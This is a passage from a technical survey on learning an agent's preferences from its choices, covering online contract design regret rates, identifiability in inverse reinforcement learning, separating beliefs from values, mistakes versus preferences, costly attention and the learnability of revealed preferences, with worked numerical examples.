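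Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*, found that the exact rate for general contracts is S^(m/(m+1)). This is faster learning than Zhu and colleagues had achieved or thought possible. Ai and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the earlier impossibility proof, which counted one outcome too many and had a gap when there were three or more outcomes. The proof gave one action a small discount and treated the agent's losses on different outcomes separately, but those losses add up and the discount offsets them only once.

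The table leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the pattern is meaningful.

| Contracts considered | Regret over S rounds | Rounds until the average loss is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, any number of outcomes | S^(2/3) | 1,000 |
| General, 2 outcomes | S^(2/3) | 1,000 |
| General, 3 outcomes | S^(3/4) | 10,000 |
| General, 5 outcomes | S^(5/6) | 1 million |
| General, 10 outcomes | S^(10/11) | 100 billion |

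With two outcomes, general contracts are no harder to learn than linear ones. The agent's choice depends only on the difference between the two payments, so the principal has one number to find. Each additional outcome adds another number. A firm that grades work from 1 to 10 and wants the best payment for each grade may never find those payments by trial and error, even with very many workers.

The linear rate applies to regret measured against the best linear contract, not the best contract of any kind. In the three-action example, the principal can keep at most 3 with a linear contract and 3.5 with the best contract of any kind. Dütting and colleagues report that with n actions, the best contract can be worth up to n times as much as the best linear one. So a principal that uses only linear contracts learns faster but may earn less.

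### Why a small change can cost so much

Linear contracts are easier because the principal loses little by being slightly too generous. In the three-action example, a share of 0.5 induces action 3 and leaves the principal with half of 6, or 3. Raising the share to 0.51 reduces the principal's payoff only to 2.94, while lowering it to 0.49 makes the agent switch to action 2 and reduces the payoff to 2.04. The principal can therefore try evenly spaced shares, because one of them will lie just above the best share and do almost as well.

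The S^(2/3) rate comes from the spacing between shares. Over a million rounds, with shares 0.01 apart and rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the principal can lose up to 0.01 a round by missing the best share, or 10,000 in total. It loses about √(100 × 1,000,000), also 10,000, while working out which of the 100 shares is best. Wider spacing would increase the first loss, and narrower spacing would increase the second.

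With general contracts, the principal can do badly by paying more as well as by paying less. Here are the best contract in the three-action example and three contracts close to it.

| Payments for rewards of 0, 1 and 7 | Agent's action | What the principal keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 and 3 | 3 | 3.50 |
| 0, 0 and 2.99 | 2 | 2.51 |
| 0, 0.01 and 3 | 2 | 2.50 |
| 0, 0.01 and 3.04 | 3 | 3.47 |

The last contract moves each payment 1 percent of the way from the best contract to the principal's own reward. Such a change never lowers the principal's profit by more than 1 percent. It raises the agent's pay for each action by 1 percent of the principal's profit from that action under the best contract. If the agent now switches actions, the new action must have been at least as profitable for the principal as the old one, because otherwise the added pay would have favored the old action. The principal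 therefore gives up 1 percent of a profit that is at least as large as before.

Zhu and colleagues show that directions close to this one are also fairly safe, so every contract has a narrow cone of others that do almost as well. Their method tries enough contracts that at least one is sure to lie in the best contract's cone. The number of cones needed to cover all possible contracts grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

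Ai and colleagues need fewer trials because they search over a quantity with which the principal's profit changes more smoothly than it does with the contract. With two outcomes, this quantity is the bonus for success plus the success probability that the bonus produces. The inequalities used earlier for the two suppliers show that a higher bonus never makes success less likely, so this sum always rises with the bonus. When the agent switches actions, the principal's profit jumps, but so does the sum. Two bonuses with nearly the same sum therefore bring nearly the same profit.

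The principal doesn't know which bonus gives which sum, but it can adjust the bonus until it reaches a target. For an agent with costs of p²/4, a bonus of b produces a success probability of 2b, so the two sum to 3b. To reach a target of 0.9, the principal posts a bonus and calculates a total equal to the bonus, plus 1 if the project succeeds. It then lowers the bonus slightly for the next trial if the total is above 0.9, or raises it slightly if the total is below. The adjustments shrink over time, and the bonus settles at 0.3. The full method runs one such search for each of many targets and gives more rounds to the targets that earn the most. The principal doesn't need to know the agent's actions or costs.

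No method can beat this rate in every case, because an agent could have so many actions that it chooses a different one in each small region of contracts. Suppose one action costs the agent slightly less than the principal would expect from the others, which makes a contract in that action's region the best. The principal can't detect this by trying contracts outside that region. To come within ε of the best profit, the principal must therefore check about (1/ε)^(m−1) regions. Each takes about 1/ε² trials because the results are random, so the total is about (1/ε)^(m+1) rounds.

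### When the agent has few actions

The hard cases require an agent with an enormous number of actions. Zhu and colleagues left open whether a principal could learn much faster when the agent has only a few. Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023) showed in *Learning Optimal Contracts* that the principal can.

In their method, the principal posts the same contract many times and records how often each outcome occurs. If the frequencies are close to a set it has already seen, it assumes the agent is taking the same "meta-action", a group of actions with similar results. If they match no existing group, it starts a new one, and if they match several, it merges them. The principal then finds where the agent switches meta-actions by testing contracts between two that induce different ones, halving the gap each time. Expected pay is a weighted sum of the payments, so the regions of contracts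 that induce the same meta-action have flat boundaries, and the principal only has to test the regions' corners. It restarts the search whenever the list of groups changes, which happens at most twice per action available to the agent.

Grouping actions by their results does little harm, because the actions the agent takes within a group must also have similar costs. If two actions had almost the same results but very different costs, the agent would never take the more costly one.

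For a fixed number of actions n, the number of rounds the principal needs grows only polynomially with the number of outcomes m. Coming within ρ of the best profit takes about mⁿ/ρ⁴ rounds, times another polynomial. Regret over S rounds grows like S^(4/5) for any number of outcomes, though the constant in front grows with m. This exponent improves on the exact rate for general contracts only when there are at least five outcomes.

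The result assumes a limit on payments. Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove that without one, no fixed number of rounds is enough, because a nearly optimal contract may require a payment larger than any the principal has tried. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately Optimal?*, show that if the rarest result an action can produce has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the principal never has to pay more than 1,000 times the value of the best result. But a principal that refuses to pay more than the best result is worth can lose up to about half of that value.

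For linear contracts, a small number of actions helps even more. *Regret Minimization for Piecewise Linear Rewards* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) reduces regret from S^(2/3) to about √(nS) for an agent with n actions. With three actions and a million rounds, regret is about 1,700 instead of 10,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The advantage disappears once n reaches S^(1/3), which is 100 actions for a million rounds.

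The method works because a larger share always pushes the agent toward actions with higher expected rewards, so the expected reward only jumps upward as the share grows. The principal first looks for large jumps and drops the shares that are clearly too low or too generous to be worth trying. It then looks for jumps half as large among the remaining shares, and so on. An earlier approach tried to locate every jump and could use a great many rounds on jumps too small to affect profit.

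If the agent can only work or not work, the principal can also begin by estimating the agent's type. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* estimates an agent's unknown cost per unit of effort with a binary search that allows for random results. The principal then commits to a contract with a safety margin for the remaining error. Regret grows like √S if the agent's type is fixed, and like S^(2/3) if types can change from round to round in the worst way for the principal.

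### When results follow a regular pattern

An agent that chooses how many hours to work has infinitely many actions, but they can be ordered from least to most work. Chen and colleagues show that two conditions are enough to avoid the exponential growth in m. A costlier action must make good results more likely, whatever standard we use for "good". Effort must also have diminishing returns, so that doubling the agent's cost less than doubles the improvement.

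The principal then uses threshold contracts, which pay a fixed amount if the result meets some standard. Suppose again that the agent's costs are p²/4. It chooses a success probability of 0.4 when the bonus is 0.2, and 0.6 when the bonus is 0.3. The agent declined to raise the probability from 0.4 to 0.6 when doing so would have added 0.04 to its expected pay, but accepted when it added 0.06. The increase therefore costs the agent between 0.04 and 0.06 (the true figure is 0.05). By trying many bonuses and several standards, the principal can trace how each part of the distribution of results improves as the agent's cost rises.

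This inference is much the same as when the principal could see actions, except that the principal must estimate each success probability from many random results. *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* (2024) also finds that a polynomial number of rounds is enough under diminishing returns, if all agents are identical.

Chen and colleagues' polynomial limit on the number of trials is still too large to be practical. When payments can't exceed the best reward, it grows like m¹¹/ε²⁰, where m is the number of outcomes and ε is the error. For 10 outcomes and an error of 0.1, that is 10³¹, while the exponential formula gives 10¹¹. If we take both formulas at face value, the polynomial one is lower at that error only with more than 36 outcomes. The method may do far better in practice than this upper limit, but the result mainly shows that the number of trials doesn't have to grow exponentially.

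It is also unclear how much regularity is necessary. Economists often assume that a better result is always stronger evidence of a costlier action. Dütting and colleagues list as an open problem whether that assumption alone would be enough.

### A good contract without the agent's costs

Chen and colleagues' method ends with a good contract even though it gets some of the agent's costs wrong. The principal learns little from threshold contracts about actions that cost the agent almost nothing, because a tiny difference in cost between such actions can accompany a large difference in results. The principal therefore guesses the missing details, calculates the best contract based on that guess, and tries it. If the profit is close to what the principal expected, it stops. Otherwise, the agent must have taken an action missing from the principal's model, so the principal adds that action with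 the results it just observed and a cost of zero, then calculates again. Chen and colleagues prove that this process stops after a polynomial number of attempts.

To protect itself against small errors in its estimates, the principal moves a contract's payments slightly toward its own rewards before trying the contract. This is the same safe direction as before. Suppose the principal in the three-action example thinks that action 3 costs 1.9 instead of 2, and has everything else right. It calculates that a payment of 2.7 for the top outcome is enough to induce action 3 and expects to keep 3.75. But the agent takes action 2, and the principal keeps 2.65. If the principal first moves each payment a tenth of the way toward its own reward for that outcome, it pays 0, 0.1 and 3.13. The agent then takes action 3 and the principal keeps 3.375, which is 0.125 less than the best possible. The same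 contract would have induced action 3 for any cost of that action up to 2.01, so the principal can't tell from its profit which of these costs is the true one.

When agents change from round to round, the principal may not learn whether they are alike. In one workforce, everyone has costs of p²/4, so a bonus of b makes each worker succeed with probability 2b. In another, each worker can either guarantee success or do nothing, and each worker's cost of guaranteeing success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to ½. Under a bonus of b, the workers whose cost is below b succeed, which is a share 2b of the total. If the principal sees one result from a new worker each time, the two workforces look the same under every bonus. If success is worth 0.8 to the principal, the best bonus is 0.4 in both cases. To tell the workforces apart, the principal would have to give the same workers the same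 bonus several times and see whether some always succeed while others never do.

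## Different preferences behind the same behaviour

The principal could tell the two workforces apart by watching the same workers for longer, but some differences in preferences stay hidden however long the principal watches. They may appear only when the principal changes something and the agents respond differently.

### Present and future rewards

Suppose two workers each look after a machine that is good or worn each day. If a worker services their machine today, it will be good tomorrow, and otherwise it will be worn. The first worker dislikes servicing, which is worth −1 to them, but a day with a good machine is worth 3 more to them than a day with a worn one. They count tomorrow's rewards half as much as today's, so servicing leaves them ½ × 3 − 1 = 0.5 better off than skipping it. The second worker doesn't care what state the machine is in but enjoys servicing it, which is worth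 0.5 to them. Both service their machines, and a bribe of just over 0.5 would persuade either worker to skip servicing for a day.

| Machine today | Choice | First worker's reward | Second worker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Service | 2 | 0.5 |
| Good | Skip | 3 | 0 |
| Worn | Service | −1 | 0.5 |
| Worn | Skip | 0 | 0 |

This is a small Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for each action in each state. It also has a discount factor γ (here ½), the weight the agent gives to a reward one period away. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, is the problem of inferring an agent's rewards from its behavior in such a process.

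The second worker's rewards come from the first's by a general recipe. Give each state a number h, called its potential, and add

γ × h(next state) − h(current state)

to every reward. Here h is 3 for a good machine and 0 for a worn one, so the reward for servicing a good machine goes from 2 to 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5. In effect, the worker receives a discounted payment for reaching a state and hands it back the next day. Over time everything cancels except the potential of the state the worker started in. That is the same for every plan, so it can't affect which plan is best.

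Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much an agent's behaviour leaves undetermined about its rewards. Their agent favours better actions but doesn't always take the best one. In each state, it takes action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and λ measures the noise in its choices.

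The noise helps the observer measure the margin. With λ = 1, both workers in the example service the machine on 62 percent of days, and the observer can infer the margin of 0.5 from this frequency. A worker who always did what was best would service the machine every day, which would show only that servicing is no worse than skipping.

But the frequencies still don't determine the rewards. Write π(a|s) for how often the agent takes action a in state s. Cao and colleagues prove that we can pick any number v(s) for each state, and exactly one set of rewards will then fit:

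f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. The number v(s) is what an agent with those rewards would expect to gain in total from state s onward (including a small term for the noise), and its behavior reveals nothing about it. Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. The machine example has four rewards, but behavior supplies only two frequencies, one for each state of the machine.

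*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to more general states and actions, and adds that behavior does not determine the rewards for situations the agent never reaches. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) explains that a similar ambiguity arises when agents play against each other.

### Changing the environment

The principal can ignore the difference between the two workers as long as nothing changes. Suppose it buys a new machine on which servicing works only half the time. The first worker's net gain from servicing is now ½ × ½ × 3 − 1 = −0.25, so they do it on only 44 percent of days, while the second worker still does it on 62 percent.

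Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can determine an agent's rewards up to a constant by watching it act in two environments, provided that the rewards stay the same and the environments differ enough. In each environment, adding certain terms to the rewards leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. The environments differ enough if constants are the only such terms they share. Changing only the discount factor can also be enough, and in one standard class of control problems it always is.

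Suppose another worker has the first worker's tastes but gives tomorrow a weight (discount factor) of only 0.2, and services the machine on 40 percent of days. The log odds of servicing are 0.5 for the patient worker and −0.4 for the impatient one. Their discount factors differ by 0.3, and this accounts for the whole gap of 0.9 in log odds, so a good machine must be worth 0.9/0.3 = 3. If the discount factors had been 0.5 and 0.49, an error of 0.01 in measuring the gap in log odds would have changed this estimate by 1.

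In a simulation with 10 states and 5 actions, Cao and colleagues inferred rewards from an agent's exact behavior with a discount factor of 0.95. These rewards reproduced the behavior almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added the same agent's behavior with a discount factor of 0.25, they recovered the true rewards up to a constant, with small numerical errors.

Two people who differ only in patience may be hard to find, but a deadline can serve the same purpose. On the last day of a temporary job, the first worker has no reason to service a machine they will never use again, while the second still enjoys doing it. Cao and colleagues show that an agent's choices as a deadline approaches can determine its rewards up to a constant. In the machine example, choices on the last two days are enough. But the principal has to observe workers' choices before many such deadlines and know what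 the machine's final condition is worth to the worker.

These results assume that rewards depend only on the current state and action. Suppose a third worker dislikes servicing as much as the first but takes pride, worth 1.5, in leaving the machine in good order. This worker's best choice is the same as the first's on any machine, because the reward depends on the state the machine ends up in. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding a potential in this way does not change the best plan in any environment, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

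### Assuming part of the answer

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares inverse reinforcement learning with a similar line of work in economics. Economists often arrive at a single set of rewards by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state. Rawat and Rust warn that a model based on a wrong assumption can fit the data perfectly and still mispredict what happens after a change. If the principal assumed that skipping is worth 0 whatever the machine's condition, it would infer the second worker's rewards even while watching the first, and would then mispredict what happens with the new machine.

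The assumption is safer when the action ends the relationship. In a 2026 study of people who read fiction in installments, described by Rawat and Rust, Lee and colleagues assumed that a reader who gives up on a series gets nothing more from it, good or bad. This sets a baseline, as the free action did in the contract example, where it let the principal learn actual costs and not just the differences between them.

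In 2018, Justin Fu and colleagues separated rewards from potentials by assuming that rewards depend only on the state. They tested the method on a simulated four-legged ant. When they disabled two of its legs, an ant trained on the separated rewards learned a new way to crawl, while one trained by a method that mainly imitates behavior failed completely. Their proof also assumes that the result of each action is certain. A worker who minds the effort of servicing doesn't fit the assumption about rewards, because the worker's reward depends partly on the action itself.

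Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same assumption and ask how many environments a principal would need if it could design them freely. Their agent always does what is best for it. No experiment can reveal the zero point or the unit of its rewards, just as counting them in dollars or cents makes no difference. Experiments also cannot rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything, since any behavior is optimal for an indifferent agent.

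The principal can learn everything else about the rewards quickly. It first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose between the two in each pair, which eliminates half the candidates for the best state. It repeats this until one is left, and finds the worst state in the same way. Then, in every other state, it offers the agent a choice of staying there or taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. By adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent, the principal learns where each state lies on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). With 1,000 states, about 27 environments are enough to place every state to within 0.01, because the principal can test all the states at once.

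Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh simulated one who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried got at least one square wrong by more than 5 on average. If the principal can try several mazes, it can choose each new one to rule out as many of the remaining possible rewards as it can. Amin and Singh prove that this works nearly as well as the best possible plan.

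### Agents who change their minds

A constant discount factor makes an agent's plans consistent over time. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies agents whose plans can be inconsistent over time. People often seem to discount hyperbolically, for example by giving a reward t periods away a weight of 1/(1 + t).

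In Skalse and Abate's example, joining a gym is worth −1, exercising in the next period is worth −16, and the benefits in the period after that are worth 30. Beforehand, the discounted value of the whole plan is −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the person has joined, the value of exercising is −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. A resolute person exercises anyway. A naïve person joins and then goes home, while a sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. An observer who sees someone stay away from the gym can't tell whether they would get little out of exercise or don't trust themselves to do it.

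Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity almost always arises for noisy versions of all three types. Whatever the agent's true rewards are, other rewards would produce the same behavior but imply a different best plan for someone who discounts at a constant rate. The only exceptions are trivial environments and cases where that constant rate matches the agent's own discount for the first period. So a principal that wants to help people stick to their long-term plans can't learn what those plans should be just by watching people in one environment.

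### Beliefs and values

A single choice is ambiguous when the agent is uncertain about the world. Suppose an employee is indifferent between a ticket that pays $100 if their factory stays open next year and one that pays $100 if it closes. They may think both outcomes are equally likely and value the money equally in both. Or they may think closure has a 1/3 chance but that $100 would be worth twice as much to them if they lost their job.

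| | Chance it stays open | Value of $100 if open | Chance it closes | Value of $100 if closed | Open: chance × value | Closed: chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First employee | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Second employee | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The second employee's figures in the last two columns are both 4/3 times the first's, so the two employees would rank every set of bets on the factory in the same order. Choices reveal only the relative size of probability times utility, and a change in either factor can offset a change in the other.

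This matters if the principal wants to use the employees' bets as a forecast, since one employee thinks closure has a 50 percent chance and the other thinks it has a 33 percent chance. It also matters if the principal changes what is at stake. If it introduced severance pay that made money no more urgent after a closure than before, the second employee would start to value the ticket on the factory staying open twice as much as the ticket on it closing.

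Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of choice under uncertainty derives a single set of probabilities from an agent's choices by adopting the convention that a given prize is worth the same in every state of the world. This convention can give the wrong probabilities. The second employee meets Savage's requirement that an agent rank prizes the same way in every state, since $100 is better than nothing whether the factory is open or closed. Savage's method would therefore assign this employee a probability of 1/2, which is not what they believe.

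The economist Edi Karni has long criticized the convention because nothing in the agent's choices supports it, so the probabilities it produces need not be the agent's beliefs. In 1990, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane added that these probabilities can depend on how we describe the prizes. In a simple version of their example, a dollar will be worth either 100 or 200 yen, and a trader is indifferent between a bet that pays a dollar in the first case and one that pays a dollar in the second. If we assume that a dollar has the same value to the trader in both cases, we infer that each case has probability 1/2. But 200 yen would be $2 in the first case and $1 in the second, so the trader values a bet that pays 200 yen in the first case twice as much as one that pays 200 yen in the second. If we assume instead that a yen has the same value in both cases, we infer that the first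 has probability 2/3.

The principal can separate an agent's beliefs from its values if it knows one of them independently. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true odds, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. Assuming that the values are known is sometimes more reasonable. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues. The players presumably want to win each game whatever the score. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and the form of the players' beliefs is restricted in some ways, their choices of where to serve reveal how they think each kind of serve affects their chances of winning.

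In 1983, Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind suggested another solution: consider what the agent would choose if the probabilities were given. The second employee would prefer the ticket on closure if told to suppose that the factory had an even chance of closing, which shows that money would matter more to them if the factory closed. But that choice is hypothetical, and a principal that wants a forecast might do better to collect bets from outsiders, who have no other stake in the factory.

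### Mistakes and values

Apart from some noise, all these agents choose what they judge best for themselves. People also make systematic mistakes, and a principal that takes a mistake for a preference will get the agent's values wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behavior can separate mistakes from preferences.

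An agent can be described by a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces that behaviour, even if the planner ignores the reward function. So behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

In the contract example, the agent took action 1 when its share of the reward was 0.2, action 2 when its share was 0.3, and action 3 when its share was 0.6. The following accounts fit those choices equally well.

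| What the agent wants | How it chooses | What would help it |
|---|---|---|
| More money and less work | Takes the best option | Higher pay |
| Less money and more work | Takes the worst option | Lower pay |
| Nothing | Has a fixed habit for each contract | Nothing |
| To do exactly what it does under each contract | Takes the best option | Leaving it alone |

A principal that only wants to predict the agent can use any of the preferences that fit the agent's behaviour, but the choice matters if the principal wants to act on the agent's behalf. Suppose the principal has to pick one of two options for an agent whose reward for each could be anything from −1 to 1. If the principal picks the first, the agent may value it at −1 and the other at 1, and so lose 2, the largest possible loss. Tossing a coin reduces the average loss in that case to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result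 that no strategy can guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible one.

Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help either, because a sufficiently strange planner can fit its behaviour in all of them. In the machine example, a second environment helped only because the observer already knew how the workers chose.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

The last three accounts in the table look contrived, but a preference for simple explanations may not eliminate them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward function in any account that fits produces the agent's behaviour, so no account that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.

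But the contrived accounts are hardly more complex than the behavior. The last one, for example, is about as simple as any account can be, because a program for it only needs to reproduce the behavior and give a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. The account in which the agent wants less money and more work is the ordinary one with two minus signs added, one reversing what the agent wants and the other reversing how it chooses.

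Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic account of a person is much more complex than these, because it would have to specify the strength of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. An account that settles all this contains information that is not in the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture.

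The conjecture is open to challenge, because a person's behavior is complex too, and perhaps the shortest description of it states what the person wants and how they go wrong. The contrived accounts would then contain the realistic one plus a few extra lines, making the realistic one slightly simpler. Even a small difference can matter. The usual way of favoring simplicity halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit, so ten extra bits would make a contrived account about a thousand times less likely. But a difference of this size depends on the programming language, and some languages would favor the reversed account over the ordinary one.

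Another objection is that the same argument would rule out finding laws of physics, since one could do without laws by putting the whole of history into the initial conditions. Physicists have found laws despite this. However, they can test laws by predicting new observations, while the accounts in the table all predict the same behaviour. A helper needs to know which part of that behaviour comes from the agent's wants, and accurate predictions do not show this.

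People may have no single reward function in their heads. In that case, no account of their preferences would be true, though some would be more useful than others. This would make the argument less surprising, but someone who wants to help would still have to choose an account.

Examining an agent's internal reasoning might help an observer identify its preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by losing. If she estimates the odds from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, she wants the money. If she judges Bob's hand from his manner and calls when she is likely to lose, she wants to please him. This works only if the observer is sure what each step in her reasoning refers to, which is hard to establish for a human brain.

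In practice, observers make assumptions about how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative, because they define what counts as reasonable behaviour, and note that people must share many of them, since we often agree about one another's mistakes. The assumptions can be modest. For example, Owain Evans and colleagues allowed for specific biases, such as hyperbolic discounting, and inferred them together with people's preferences.

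The inequalities for the contract example rest on an assumption of this kind, that the agent does what is best for itself. It is implausible that a paid worker wants less money and keeps choosing more by mistake, but we judge this from what we already know about people, not from this agent's choices.

### The cost of paying attention

Avoiding some mistakes isn't worth the attention it would take. In 2015, Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean showed how to test whether an agent's errors fit this explanation, and how to put limits on how much of a burden attention is to the agent. Their method requires the observer to know the true state of the world each time the agent chooses, how likely each state was beforehand, and what each action is worth to the agent in each state.

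Suppose an inspector accepts or rejects products and earns the same bonus for every correct decision. Costly attention can explain the inspector's decisions only if they pass two tests. The first, which Caplin had developed with Daniel Martin, is whether the inspector makes good use of what they have noticed. Suppose 80 percent of products are good, and the inspector accepts 85 percent of the good ones and 60 percent of the bad ones. Then 76 percent of their decisions are correct, but 80 percent would have been correct if they had accepted everything. Costly attention can't explain this, because the inspector would do better by ignoring what they saw.

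The other test compares decisions under different bonuses. Suppose now that half the products are good, and that the inspector is right 80 percent of the time for a $10 bonus but only 70 percent for a $20 bonus. If they had switched the two levels of attention, they would have lost $1 on average at the lower bonus and gained $2 at the higher one, with the same total effort. No cost of attention can therefore make the original choices optimal. Caplin and Dean prove that if an agent passes the first test, and no such rearrangement across any number of decision problems would help, then some cost of attention explains all the choices.

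An inspector who passes both tests also reveals something about the cost. Suppose half the products are good and the inspector responds to the bonus as follows.

| Bonus per correct decision | Share of decisions that are correct | What follows for the cost of attention per product |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 50% | 70% accuracy costs at least $1 |
| $10 | 70% | 70% accuracy costs at most $2, and 80% costs at least $1 more than 70% |
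| $20 | 80% | 80% accuracy costs at most $2 more than 70% |

At a bonus of $5, the inspector guessed. Looking closely enough to be right 70 percent of the time would have raised their expected bonus by 20 percent of $5, or $1, so it must cost them at least that much. At a bonus of $10, the gain was $2 and the inspector did look that closely, so it costs them at most $2. The same reasoning gives limits on the cost of going from 70 to 80 percent, which put the total cost of 80 percent accuracy between $2 and $4. The inspector never reached 90 percent, so these choices put no upper limit on what it would cost.

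These inequalities are of the same kind as those in the contract example, with attention in place of work. Guessing takes no attention, so it corresponds to the free action. As in Afriat's theorem, the choices do not determine every feature of the cost. Caplin and Dean prove that if any cost function fits the choices, so does one in which better information never costs less.

The method can separate the cost of attention from the agent's values because it takes the values as given. If the inspector privately hates to reject a good product, for example because they know the people who made it, the bonus is only part of what motivates them. They may then accept doubtful products to avoid rejecting good ones, while the principal concludes that they aren't looking closely.

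The formula for the noisy optimizer raises the same difficulty. Economists usually assume that the apparent noise comes from passing tastes that the agent knows about and the observer doesn't, while some computer scientists treat it as error. Rawat and Rust mention a third explanation, that the agent finds it hard to learn about its options. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that one natural measure of the cost of information leads to the same formula when the options look alike beforehand. A principal who sees only choice frequencies in a single setting can't tell which explanation is right, but the right remedy depends on it. Better lighting might help an inspector who finds it tiring to look closely, but it wouldn't help one whose tastes change from day to day.

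## How many recorded choices it takes to predict an agent

Even a principal that doesn't care which preferences lie behind an agent's behavior has to predict the agent's future choices from its recorded ones. A utility function built by Afriat's method often predicts them poorly. In *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2018; first version 2012) point out that such a function takes as much space to describe as the recorded purchases, so it tends to fit them too closely.

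The principal here is passive. It might be a wholesaler that sees what a shopper buys at prices other people set.

### What counts as learning

Computer scientists use a standard called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Each day's prices and the buyer's budget are drawn at random from a fixed distribution that the principal doesn't know. The buyer takes the best basket it can afford. After m days, the principal must produce a rule that predicts the buyer's basket for any prices and budget. The rule's error is the probability that it predicts the wrong basket on a new day drawn from the same distribution.

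A class of utility functions is learnable if, for any ε and δ above zero, some finite number of days is enough to keep the error at or below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The same number of days has to work for every distribution of prices and every buyer in the class. The δ allows for an unlucky sample, and the ε for rare situations that the sample missed.

### Why increasing and concave is not enough

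In 2006, Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra proved that no finite number of days is enough to predict the buyer if the principal assumes only that utility is increasing and concave, meaning the buyer wants more of everything and has diminishing returns. Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2022) explain in *Exact inference from finite market data* that the set of possible buyers is too varied.

In a simple example, apples and bread always cost $1 a unit, and the shopper's budget is equally likely to be any of the 10,000 amounts from $100.01 to $200.00. Since only the budget changes, a shopper who spends everything can't violate GARP. We can therefore assign "all apples" or "all bread" to each amount in any pattern, and by Afriat's theorem some increasing, concave utility function will produce those purchases. A principal that has seen the shopper buy only apples with $150.00 and again with $150.02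 still can't tell which the shopper will buy with $150.01.

After 1,000 days, the principal has seen about 10 percent of the amounts. It can only guess at the rest, so it gets at least 45 percent of new days wrong, averaged over all these shoppers. A longer record would help with this shopper, but we could cancel that gain by dividing the budgets into tenths of a cent.

In learning theory, a class of utility functions shatters a set of situations if every pattern of choices in them fits some function in the class. Beigman and Vohra used the fat-shattering dimension, which is the size of the largest set the class can shatter when the alternatives in each situation must be clearly different, such as all apples or all bread. This dimension is infinite for increasing, concave utility functions.

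Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, apply a similar measure, the VC dimension, to choices between two uncertain prospects. A theory's VC dimension is the size of the largest set of such questions for which every pattern of answers fits the theory. Up to that size, an experimenter can pick questions that could never refute the theory, so a good fit to those answers is no evidence for it. Basu and Echenique compare three theories of agents that don't mind risk but don't know the odds.

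| Theory | How the agent judges a prospect | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | By its average payoff under one set of probabilities | Grows in proportion to the number of possible states of the world |
| Choquet expected utility | By an average whose weights need not add up as probabilities do | Grows exponentially with the number of states |
| Max–min expected utility | By its worst average under several sets of probabilities | Infinite with three or more states |

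With 10 states, 11 questions are enough to rule out a rigged test of expected utility. The Choquet theory requires more than 250 questions with 10 states and more than 180,000 with 20. Economists developed the two looser theories to explain choices that expected utility can't, and this flexibility makes them harder to learn.

### Ruling out jumps

The shopper in the example is strange because one extra cent can turn 150 apples into 150 loaves. Beigman and Vohra also showed that prediction becomes possible if the principal can rule out such jumps. It is enough to know a number L such that a small change in prices and income changes the basket by at most L times as much.

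Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2022), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, give a sample size for this case. For ℓ goods and an average error of ε in the predicted basket, a sufficient number of observations is about

(1/ε²) × [ln²(1/ε) × (L/ε)^(ℓ+1) + ln(1/δ)].

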